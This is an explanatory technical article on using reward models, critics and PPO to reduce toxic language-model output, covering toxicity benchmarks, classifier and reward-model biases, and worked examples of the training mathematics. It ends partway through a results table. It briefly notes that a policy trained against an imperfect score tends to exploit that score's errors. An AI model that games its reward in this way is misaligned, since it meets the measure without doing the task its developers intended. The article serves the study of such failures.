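# Value critics and reward models for steering language models away from toxic output

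## Toxic text, reward models and critics: the basic ideas

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, much of it from the web, and it learns grammar and facts but also how people insult, threaten and demean one another. Researchers try to steer models away from such toxic output with a second network that scores text. A reward model gives a single score to a finished text, while a critic predicts that score from an incomplete text. Developers can use the scores to retrain the language model or to correct its choice of words as it writes.

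Toxicity here means rude, hateful, threatening or sexually abusive language. In practice, a text counts as toxic when a particular classifier or group of raters labels it that way. Much of the older research relies on Perspective, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that estimates the probability that a comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. Researchers usually use 0.5 as the threshold for toxicity.

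### How a harmless prompt can end in toxic text

A model trained to predict web text gives some probability to everything web text contains. Insults sometimes follow ordinary openings on the web, so they sometimes do in the model's output too. The model samples from its probabilities, so an unlikely continuation will appear if it generates text often enough. Once the text contains an abusive word, the model conditions every later word on it.

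Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured this in *RealToxicityPrompts*. The models they tested are now outdated, but later work still uses their prompts and metrics. They took 100,000 sentences from an open replica of the web text used to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Toxic sentences are rare online, so they drew 25,000 from each of four equal bands of Perspective score instead of sampling at random. They cut every sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts were themselves toxic and 77,000 were not. Five models wrote 25 continuations for each prompt, none longer than 20 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one).

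Gehman and colleagues summarised the results with two metrics. Expected maximum toxicity takes the worst score among a prompt's 25 continuations and averages it over all N prompts:

$$\text{EMT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ \max_{i=1,\dots,25}\ \text{tox}(y_{j,i})$$

where $y_{j,i}$ is the i-th continuation of prompt j. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation at 0.5 or above. A prompt with 24 continuations at 0.05 and one at 0.8 therefore adds 0.8 to the first average and counts in full towards the second.

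On the non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and wrote something toxic at least once for 48% of them. On the toxic prompts, the figures were 0.75 and 88%. GPT-3, with well over a thousand times as many parameters, did no better on the non-toxic prompts (0.52 and 50%). Some of the innocuous prompts that led every model to write toxic text ended in an opening quotation mark or in the first half of a stock phrase, such as "full of".

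Gehman and colleagues found that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training corpus scored as toxic, which is consistent with training text causing toxic output but doesn't prove it. They got better evidence by training GPT-2 further on selected documents. Expected maximum toxicity on harmless prompts fell from 0.51 to 0.37 after training on non-toxic documents and rose to 0.69 after training on toxic ones.

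Both metrics describe the worst of 25 attempts, so neither gives the risk a user runs with a single answer. In a small replication reported in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Satishkumar (2026) generated one continuation per prompt with the smallest GPT-2, and 4.2% of these scored as toxic. This result is closer to the 48% reported in 2020 than it looks. If every continuation carried an independent 4.2% risk, 25 of them would include a toxic one about two times in three, since $1 - 0.958^{25} \approx 0.66$. The 2020 figure is lower than that, as one would expect if the risk is concentrated in certain prompts, although the two studies also used different samples.

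More recent open models do better on harmless prompts, at least after training to follow instructions. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. On non-toxic prompts, they report an expected maximum toxicity of 0.35 for the base version and 0.22 for the instruction-tuned version. On toxic prompts, the values were 0.84 and 0.56. They used a different prompt set, and their "toxicity probability" is an average score, so only the broad pattern can be compared with the 2020 results.

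Prompts designed to provoke toxic output still often succeed. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports toxic responses in 34% to 40% of cases for four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models. Its prompts came from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements that express prejudice against minority groups without slurs. Because this was a stress test, the figures don't estimate how often the same models give toxic responses to ordinary requests.

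### Toxicity and harmful content

Toxicity is narrower than harm. Harmful content includes toxic language, dangerous instructions and other answers to requests that a model should refuse. Polite instructions for making a poison, for example, would probably get a low toxicity score, yet most developers want a model to refuse to write them. ToxiGen was built to cover a grey area within toxicity, the politely worded stereotypes that a reader may find hateful and a classifier may miss.

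Older studies mostly measure toxicity, while recent ones mostly measure harmful content. A few measure both. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) tested one decoding method on RealToxicityPrompts and on a chatbot task, where the training data recorded which of two replies people found more helpful or less harmful. Success on the first task is weak evidence about the second, since a reply can do harm without containing a rude word.

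### Writing as a sequence of choices

Reward models and critics come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its decisions. To apply it to text, Liu and colleagues treat each new token as a decision. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the text generated so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. Adding that token to the state gives the next state, $s_{t+1}$, so the only randomness is in how the model samples tokens.

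The definitions are easier to follow with an invented example, in which a model has written half a sentence and three tokens could come next. Some of the ways the sentence could then end are toxic.

| Next token | Probability | Chance of a non-toxic ending | Product | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | +0.15 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | +0.05 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | −0.45 |

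The policy is the language model seen as a chooser of tokens. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far:

$$\pi(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad \text{for instance } \pi(\text{A} \mid s_t) = 0.5$$

The reward model takes a prompt x and a finished text y and returns one number, $r(x, y)$. Developers train it on labelled texts or on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. For the example, suppose it returns 1 for every non-toxic ending and 0 for every toxic one.

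The value function gives the reward that an unfinished text can expect, if the same policy goes on to complete it:

$$V^{\pi}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r(x, y) \mid s_t \,\right]$$

With rewards of 1 and 0, the value is simply the probability of a non-toxic ending. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the general rule that the value of a state is the average over the possible actions, weighted by the probability of each. For the half-written sentence this comes to

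$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.75$$

Nobody can do this sum for real text. Twenty more tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about $10^{94}$ endings. The critic is a network that estimates the answer instead:

$$V_{\phi}(s_t) \approx V^{\pi}(s_t)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the critic's own weights. Some papers call it a value model or a value network. To train it, developers typically let the policy finish many texts, score the results with the reward model, and fit the critic's prediction at each token to the outcome.

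The advantage measures how much one token raises or lowers the expected reward. When the reward arrives only at the end of the text, it is the value after the token minus the value before it:

$$A^{\pi}(s_t, a_t) = V^{\pi}(s_{t+1}) - V^{\pi}(s_t)$$

Token C has an advantage of 0.3 − 0.75, or −0.45. Token B's advantage is slightly positive, even though a fifth of its endings are toxic, because the advantage compares a token with the policy's average. The three advantages sum to zero when weighted by the policy's probabilities.

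The last definition is a brake. A policy that pursues the score alone may drift into text that the reward model overrates and that readers find dull, repetitive or useless. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which charges the policy for departing from the probabilities of the base model, the version from before the steering:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r(x, y) \,\right] - \beta\, \text{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\right)$$

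At a single step, the divergence is the average of $\log\left(\pi(a \mid s)/\pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)\right)$ over the tokens that the new policy chooses. Suppose training moves half of C's probability to A, so that the policy becomes 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The expected reward rises from 0.75 to 0.81, and the divergence at this step is about 0.04. With β at 0.1, the penalty is about 0.004, so the gain of 0.06 easily outweighs it. With β at 2, the penalty is about 0.08, which exceeds the gain, and the policy would do better to stay closer to the base policy.

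In one common training method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), developers subtract this penalty token by token. A PPO critic therefore predicts the final reward minus the penalties still to come, which differs slightly from the definition above. The advantage also includes the penalty for the current token.

### Finished text and unfinished text

A reward model is usually a language model with a small added layer that can produce a number at every token. Standard training uses only the number at the last token, so the earlier numbers may not be meaningful, and the reward model may not work as a critic.

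Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, found that standard reward models judge unfinished answers poorly. He trained seven of them, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on pairs of answers with a known preference. The models picked the preferred answer in 84% to 94% of cases when shown both answers in full, but in only 48% to 60% when shown the first half of each, where chance is 50%. Nikulkov then added two terms to the training objective that pull the score at every token towards the scores that follow it. With these terms, the largest model reached 88.9% on half answers with no loss on whole ones, so a lack of information in the half answers cannot be the main reason for the poor results. The gain was much smaller for some of the small models. The pairs were general assistant answers, so the exact figures may not carry over to toxicity, but the problem should,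 because it comes from the way developers train reward models and not from the subject of the text.

The other difference is that a reward model's score depends only on the text, whereas the value that a critic estimates also depends on the policy that will finish the text. In the example, the 0.3 after token C describes what this policy tends to write next. Another policy might assign the same probabilities to A, B and C but recover better from C and end the sentence decently in 60% of cases. The value of the half-written sentence would then be 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.12 = 0.81, and the advantage of C would shrink from −0.45 to −0.21, although the text is the same.

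Text can therefore have a low value even if nothing in it so far is offensive. "Full of" is inoffensive, but its value is low if the policy usually finishes it badly. A critic can also go out of date, because the correct predictions change as training changes the policy. Lambert describes critic training as an ongoing process that draws new texts from the current policy. How much an outdated critic matters in practice is an open question. Nikulkov reports that one of his modified reward models worked as the critic in PPO even with its weights frozen, which suggests that moderate changes in the policy do not always spoil the estimates.

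### Where a score can act

Surana and colleagues group the main remedies for toxic output by when developers intervene, and a score can help at each stage.

The earliest point to intervene is the training data. A classifier scores documents, and developers drop the worst or continue training on the cleanest, so the model learns different probabilities. In the example, C might never have reached 0.2. Gehman and colleagues tried further training on non-toxic documents, and the 0.37 that remained afterwards shows that clean data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

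Developers can also change the weights of an existing model. The policy generates texts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. A critic provides the value estimates used to compute those advantages. After training, the model can generate text without the critic.

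Finally, a score can influence the next token without changing the model's weights. At each step, a critic or some other scorer rates the candidates, and the decoding procedure (the rule that turns probabilities into a choice) shifts probability away from C for this sentence only. Developers don't have to retrain the model, but the scorer must run every time the model writes, which can make generation much slower. In tests by Gehman and colleagues, one early method of this kind, which used a toxicity classifier to adjust GPT-2's internal activations, took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for GPT-2 alone.

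## What the reward model learns to call toxic

All of these interventions depend on a score, which developers usually obtain either from a classifier trained on labelled comments or from a reward model trained on comparisons between answers. Either way, the network learns to imitate particular people's judgements of particular texts. It reproduces their oversights, and its scores are least trustworthy for kinds of writing that rarely appeared in the training data. A policy that optimizes the score will tend to exploit these errors.

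### Classifiers trained on labelled comments

Perspective, the classifier that produced most of the older toxicity figures, has been free to use since 2017. Jigsaw built it with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team and also released training data, including about two million comments from the Civil Comments platform. A developer can use one minus such a classifier's toxicity score as the reward, so a text scored at 0.8 gets a reward of 0.2.

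*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the tool, suggests that its classifier learned a broader category of toxicity than the one Jigsaw published. Jigsaw's public definition requires both rudeness and a likelihood of driving people away, but the instructions to raters let either suffice. The classifier also scores a text without any information about who wrote it, to whom, or what came before.

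Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters of a text. That is enough for the 20-token continuations in RealToxicityPrompts but not for a chatbot's answer of several paragraphs, so abuse near the end of such an answer would not lower the policy's reward.

The number itself is easy to misread. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic, which resembles no real collection of text. Suppose that a score were an exact probability under that even split. In a collection where only one text in 25 is toxic, the prior odds are 1 to 24, and a score of 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) would give

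$$4 \times \frac{1}{24} = \frac{1}{6}, \qquad \text{a probability of about } 14\%$$

This correction does not change the ranking of the texts, so it matters less for choosing between two continuations than for reporting what share of a model's output is toxic.

### Reward models trained on comparisons

A reward model trained on comparisons needs no explicit definition of toxicity, because the standard is implicit in the raters' choices. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Developers write guidelines that cover aims such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and crowdworkers use them to choose between two answers to the same prompt. The reward model then learns scores that make the recorded choices probable.

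The standard assumption comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. The probability that a rater prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the choice that the rater actually made:

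$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Suppose a rater preferred a calm reply to an insulting one, but a half-trained reward model gives the calm reply 0.4 and the insulting one 1.2. The difference is −0.8, so the model assigns the rater's choice a probability of 0.31, and the loss is 1.17. Training raises the first score and lowers the second, with a gradient of 1 − 0.31 = 0.69 on each. If the scores later reach 1.5 and −0.5, the difference is 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. The gradient has shrunk to 0.12, so this pair has little further effect on training.

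Adding 100 to both scores would leave the loss unchanged. A score of this kind therefore has no natural zero and no threshold above which a text is acceptable, and scores from two different reward models aren't comparable.

One mark per pair causes trouble when the aims conflict. Suppose a user asks how to open a neighbour's lock, and one answer explains while the other refuses. The explanation is more helpful and the refusal is less harmful, so a rater who can mark only one of them has to settle the trade-off privately. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, note that a single preference judgement can't capture several dimensions at once. Developers can instead collect separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, train a reward model on each, and add up the scores. In an invented example:

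| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Total, equal weights | Total, harmlessness counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Refuses | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

With two models, the developer sets the balance between them explicitly and can change it without collecting new labels. The weights still need tuning because each model's scores have an arbitrary scale. A model trained separately on harm, with examples only of what to avoid, may also come to penalise whole subjects.

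### Identity terms and dialect

Toxicity classifiers have long flagged harmless sentences that merely name a group. Hartmann and colleagues report that statements such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic in Jigsaw's early tests. Jigsaw published this failure and ran a public competition on it, but later audits found that Perspective flags LGBTQIA+ content and reclaimed slurs too often. A plausible reason is that identity terms and slurs often occur in abusive comments, so a classifier can do well on its training data by treating the words themselves as signs of toxicity.

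Some reward models trained on comparisons behave similarly. Christian and colleagues used ten highly ranked open models to score every token in each model's vocabulary, up to about 256,000 tokens, as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In a small model built on Google's Gemma, "LOVE" scored 4.56 and "blacks" scored −9.25, close to "killers" at −9.31. Across their analyses, they found that the models systematically devalued references to certain groups, including "Black people" and "Jews".

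They suggest harmlessness training as a possible cause, which would make sense if raters mostly saw such words in answers they rejected. But the test is artificial, and a word's low rank as the greatest thing ever doesn't show that the reward model treats it as toxic. For example, "pathologist" also scored −9.25.

More researchers have studied dialect, but their results are harder to interpret. Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that toxicity classifiers were more likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Mire and colleagues asked whether reward models have the same problem. They took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test set in which each prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected answer, and used rules for grammar and pronunciation to rewrite the prompts and answers in African American English. They tested 17 reward models on both versions.

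All 17 reward models picked the preferred answer less often in African American English than in mainstream English. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In one example, the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. One model scored the refusal higher in mainstream English, but scored an answer that supplied a PIN higher in African American English. Such errors affect safety as well as fairness, because the reward would favour the harmful answer for some users only.

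Mire and colleagues also compared each answer's score with that of its rewritten version. All 17 models scored the mainstream version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. But the rewritten text may have sounded odd as well as dialectal. When the developers of the pronunciation rules tested them on social media posts, speakers rated the results only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs with human-written text, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no significant difference. A weakness of this second set is that it consists largely of tweets, which the models had to score without a prompt.

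Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, changed the dialect of the question instead. She gave ten reward models, from 3 to 70 billion parameters, the same reasoning problems in both dialects, with the same correct answer. If only meaning counted, each pair would get equal scores. Eight of the ten models showed a significant difference, but the effects were small (at most a quarter of a standard deviation) and their direction depended on the task. Averaged over the models, scores were higher for mainstream English on algorithm problems and for African American English on logic and planning problems.

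When Elle scored single tokens without context, these models gave higher scores to tokens found only in dialect texts than to those found only in mainstream texts. The models therefore don't penalise dialect words as such, so a list of penalised words can't explain the gaps, and a developer couldn't close them by correcting such a list.

Together, the two audits give good evidence that dialect affects reward scores, but much weaker evidence that it always lowers them. Neither audit measured toxicity directly. The evidence that African American English itself scores as toxic still comes from the classifier studies, whose findings are more consistent.

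### Prejudice in polite words

The opposite error is to miss hostility that contains no offensive vocabulary. Hartmann and colleagues cite earlier findings that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate speech, which readers can recognise only with background knowledge, and detects antisemitism only at a very basic level. In another of their examples, a test on tweets by members of the US Congress, its F1 score against human judgements of incivility did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases found, and 1 is perfect). Perspective was not built to measure political incivility, so researchers who use it for that purpose are partly responsible for this failure.

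Reward models have more information because they score an answer together with its prompt. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 of them and examined five strong ones closely. The five were tested on 1,183 pairs of a safe and an unsafe answer, covering five risk categories, and four of them did worst on discrimination. These four chose the safe answer in 76% to 86% of the discrimination pairs, compared with 90% to 96% of the pairs about hazardous information.

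Their stereotype test used short contexts with two possible continuations, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. The leading models tended to favour the anti-stereotypical continuation for race and religion, and the stereotypical one for gender and occupation. These preferences can cancel out when averaged over all subjects, so an overall bias score near zero may hide two opposite biases.

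A developer couldn't avoid the problem by picking the model with the best general score. Across 24 models, Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that those with higher RewardBench scores tended to be better at avoiding stereotypes about race (correlation 0.56) and religion (0.52) but worse at avoiding stereotypes about gender (−0.37). One possible explanation, which they didn't test, is that people who write and rate preference data notice racial prejudice more readily than gender stereotypes such as the assumption that a nurse is a woman.

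Their work also shows that reward models are sensitive to prompt format, so an audit that uses a single template can make a bias look larger or smaller than it is. The models at first performed near chance on two sets of ethics questions. In the first set, this was partly because many pairs joined unrelated texts. On properly matched pairs, changing only the wording of the prompt raised one model's accuracy from 39% to nearly 100%.

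### Languages other than English

Perspective covers 18 languages, but its scores aren't comparable across them. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. If the reward were one minus the toxicity score, the policy would receive 0.90 for the Hindi insult and 0.03 for the English one. Perspective has the opposite problem in German, which it rates as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Training on that reward could teach a policy to avoid harmless German sentences.

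The audits of reward models described here all used English. Christian and colleagues say they did so because developers train these models mostly on English data, which is also a reason to expect larger errors in other languages. Without comparable tests, nobody knows the size or direction of those errors.

### Whose judgement the score contains

People disagree about what is toxic, and Hartmann and colleagues point to work showing that raters' identities and beliefs influence their labels in contested cases. Jigsaw never documented who its raters were, so outsiders can measure Perspective's biases but can't trace them to a cause. Mire and colleagues describe a similar lack of information about the people who rate preference data, and they found little African American English in the datasets.

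The Bradley–Terry loss has no way to record why raters differ. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. The loss is lowest when the model's probability matches the split:

$$\sigma(r_A - r_B) = 0.6 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r_A - r_B = \log\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

The difference in reward is the same whether every rater is slightly unsure or two groups hold firm and opposite views. In both cases A has the higher reward, so a policy that maximizes this reward alone will always choose it. The 40% who disagreed only make the margin smaller. This is reasonable if the disagreement is random error, but if the minority consists mainly of the people the text insults, it discards the judgements that one might most want to keep.

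*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the opinions implied by reward models' scores with those of different demographic groups on controversial topics. The models matched several groups poorly and could systematically reward harmful stereotypes. Prompts that asked for the preferences of a particular group did not fully correct this.

A reward model also keeps some leanings of the language model it is built on, even after training on raters' comparisons. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models built on Gemma or Meta's Llama. Among answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

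To rule out differences in the preference data, the team trained its own reward models from both starting points with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. More data reduced it, and about 100,000 comparisons removed most of the difference between Llama and Gemma. But a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. Two models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also showed a large gap, though their training method preserves more of the original network.

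Christian and colleagues didn't test toxicity, and a preference for "freedom" over "love" is harmless in itself. But their result implies that two developers with identical labels of toxic and acceptable answers could end up with different rewards, especially if they have only a few thousand comparisons.

If disagreement about toxicity reflects real differences between people, one remedy is to give up the single standard. Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Global Norm*, tested seven ways of fitting a model's output to individual users without retraining it. They used PRISM, a dataset in which identified participants rated chatbot answers from 0 to 100. For each user they computed a sensitivity to six kinds of toxicity, such as insults and threats. Each sensitivity is the average Perspective score of the answers the user rated, weighted by how much the user disliked them:

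$$s_{u,c} = \frac{\sum_r d_{u,r}\,\tau_c(r)}{\sum_r d_{u,r}}, \qquad d_{u,r} = 1 - \frac{\text{rating}}{100}$$

where $\tau_c(r)$ is the score of answer r in category c. Take a user who saw two answers with insult scores of 0.40 and 0.05. If she rated the insulting one 10 and the other 90, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and her sensitivity to insults is 0.365. With the ratings reversed, it would be 0.085.

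The researchers then ran Llama 3.1 8B on 200 prompts, three times per method. The methods included adding instructions to the prompt, changing token probabilities or internal activations, and choosing among finished answers. The researchers measured error as the average gap, over the six categories, between the Perspective scores of the new answer and those of the answer the user had liked best. All seven methods reduced this error by 28% to 47%.

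The method that reduced toxicity most placed a safety instruction and three examples before the prompt. It also had the lowest accuracy on a standard test of knowledge, so part of the gain came with a loss of general quality. Fluency results were mixed, and one of the weaker methods produced the most fluent text.

The best method hardly personalised its answers. Diaconescu and colleagues checked whether each user's largest improvements fell in the categories to which that user was most sensitive, and the match was close to chance for this method. It mostly made all answers milder, which brought them closer to nearly every user's favourite. Four other methods, with reductions of 28% to 35%, targeted individual profiles better. The gains also differed between demographic groups, and one method that rewrote the user's prompt increased the error for mixed-race users.

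The profiles are a weak measure of what people find offensive. A user who only saw answers with an insult score of 0.05 gets a sensitivity of 0.05, whatever ratings she gives, so the profile partly reflects what she was shown. It also inherits Perspective's errors on dialect and identity terms, as Diaconescu and colleagues acknowledge. Their results are a reasonable argument against treating one threshold as right for everyone, but they don't yet show that a model can learn a particular person's threshold.

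### The closure of Perspective

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, researchers who already have access to Perspective can use it until 31 December 2026, but Jigsaw accepted new usage requests only until February. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

Published scores were hard to reproduce even before the announcement, because Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time without giving researchers version numbers to cite. Hartmann and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Pozzobon and colleagues, who rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 moved the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known benchmark.

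A shift in that direction makes newer work look better than it is. If a team scored its own method with the later version and copied the baseline figures from an older paper, the method could appear to reduce toxicity even if it had no effect. Comparisons are more reliable when one team scored all the systems at about the same time.

After the shutdown, nobody will be able to score new text with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues have archived its scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 public datasets, but repeating a steering experiment produces new continuations that aren't in the archive. Anyone who wants to check an old result will have to regenerate the baseline's output and score both systems with a different tool, and the new figures won't be comparable with the published ones.

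None of the available replacements is neutral. Detoxify, the most widely used open classifier, was trained on data from three Jigsaw competitions, so it shares much of the same idea of toxicity, and its developers warn in the documentation of bias against vulnerable minorities. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the company can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw did. Open-weight safety classifiers such as Llama Guard take the definition of harm from a written prompt, so two studies can use the same weights but measure different things. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using human labels where possible, or calibrated open-weight classifiers alongside them, and publishing the exact version and any prompts.

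## Training the model against the reward, and what the critic adds

Once developers have a scorer, even an imperfect one, they can train the policy to write text that scores well. PPO does this in repeated rounds. The critic's only role is to help determine which tokens raised or lowered the score, and many recent methods leave it out.

### One round of PPO

PPO normally keeps four networks in memory: the policy, a frozen copy of the base model, the reward model and the critic. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) calculates in detail how much memory this takes for a model with 7 billion parameters.

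The policy begins by writing answers to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each finished answer, and the base model supplies the probability that it would have given to each token. The algorithm combines the two into a reward for every token:

$$\hat r_t = \begin{cases} -\beta \log\dfrac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a_t\mid s_t)} & \text{before the last token} \\[2ex] r(x,y) - \beta \log\dfrac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a_t\mid s_t)} & \text{at the last token} \end{cases}$$

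Only the last token receives the reward model's score, and the others receive just the KL penalty. Suppose earlier rounds have moved the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With β at 0.1, the value Dai and colleagues used, choosing A lowers the reward by 0.1 × log(0.6/0.5), or about 0.018. Choosing C raises it by about 0.069, because the policy now picks C less often than the base model did. The penalty therefore pulls the policy back towards the base model's behaviour, including its toxic output.

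The return from a given token onwards is the sum of the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \hat r_k$$

The critic then estimates the expected return before each token, and the algorithm turns these estimates into advantages. The usual method is generalized advantage estimation. It starts from the one-step change in value and adds later changes with shrinking weights. Without a discount for later rewards, the formulas are

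$$\delta_t = \hat r_t + V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

where the value after the last token is zero and λ lies between 0 and 1.

The table covers a text in which the policy writes a harmless opening token, then C, then two more tokens that make the sentence toxic, so the final reward is 0. It leaves out the KL penalty. The last column shows the training signal without a critic, when the algorithm subtracts the average reward of 0.75 from the final reward and assigns the difference to every token.

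| Token | Value before | Advantage, λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | No critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 0.75 | 0.00 | −0.29 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| C | 0.75 | −0.45 | −0.58 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Next | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.75 |
| Last | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.75 |

With λ at 0, the opening token is not penalized and C is penalized most, although the reward arrived two tokens later. C's advantage of −0.45 comes from the original example, where A's was +0.15 and B's was +0.05. This credit assignment is the critic's main contribution.

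λ sets how far to rely on the critic. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) explain in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* that λ = 0 gives low variance but high bias, since any error in the critic goes straight into the advantages. With λ = 1, the actual outcome replaces the later estimates, which removes the bias but adds noise. The opening token then gets an advantage of −0.75 in this text but +0.25 in each of the three texts out of four that end well. These advantages average to zero, but only over many texts.

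Next, the algorithm updates the policy. It maximises the average over all tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The clipping removes any gain from moving a token's probability too far in one round, which limits the damage a single batch of misleading scores can do. Dai and colleagues set ε to 0.1, so in a round that starts from the original probabilities, the objective stops improving once A has risen from 0.5 to 0.55 or C has fallen from 0.2 to 0.18.

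Finally, the algorithm adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between its estimates and the texts' actual returns, and the next round begins with new texts from the updated policy.

### Does the critic discourage toxicity?

The reward model determines which text the policy is steered away from, even when the steering comes through the critic. The critic's estimate drops at C only because the reward model gave low scores to earlier texts that continued from C. If the reward model had scored those texts highly, the critic would have learned a high value for the same half-sentence.

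There is also a mathematical reason why the critic can't add a standard of its own. A policy update multiplies each token's advantage by the gradient of its log-probability. Subtracting any number b(s) that depends only on the text so far leaves the average update unchanged:

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla \log \pi(a\mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a\mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

Subtracting the value from the reward makes the updates less noisy without changing their average. In the three-token example, where the value is 0.75 and each update uses one text, this cuts the variance of the update to the score behind A's probability by about three-quarters, from 0.18 to 0.04. The policy then needs fewer texts to learn the same thing.

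*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point when it compares critics with models that reward each step of an answer. A critic used as a baseline doesn't change the goal of training, but a flawed step reward does, so the policy can learn to exploit that reward.

This argument is exact only when λ is 1. With a smaller λ, the advantage also depends on the critic's estimate of the value after the token, and an error in that estimate can push the policy the wrong way. If the critic wrongly estimated the value after C as 0.9, the advantage of C at λ = 0 would be +0.15, and training would encourage C until new returns corrected the estimate. A bad critic can therefore increase toxicity for a while, although a good one makes it easier for the policy to learn what the reward model already penalises.

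According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), existing methods for language models use the critic only to reduce variance. *S3AC* (2026), a recent framework for training models to reason, also uses the critic's estimate, made before any text is generated, to help choose training prompts. The reward still determines what counts as a good answer. Developers can also keep the critic after training and use its estimates to influence the output directly as the model generates text.

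### PPO results on toxicity

Two open experiments use PPO with a toxicity classifier as the reward. Neither compares training with and without a critic, so they test only the procedure as a whole.

Hugging Face's *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO* is an example for users of TRL, the company's open library for training language models by reinforcement learning. The reward came from a classifier of hateful text. For prompts, Hugging Face used openings from RealToxicityPrompts with a toxicity score above 0.3, so that the models would produce enough toxic text to learn from. It then gave each model 400 toxic comments from a different dataset and scored the next 30 tokens.

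| Model | Parameters | Mean toxicity before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 0.163 | 0.115 | 29% |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 0.188 | 0.092 | 51% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 0.170 | 0.151 | 11% |

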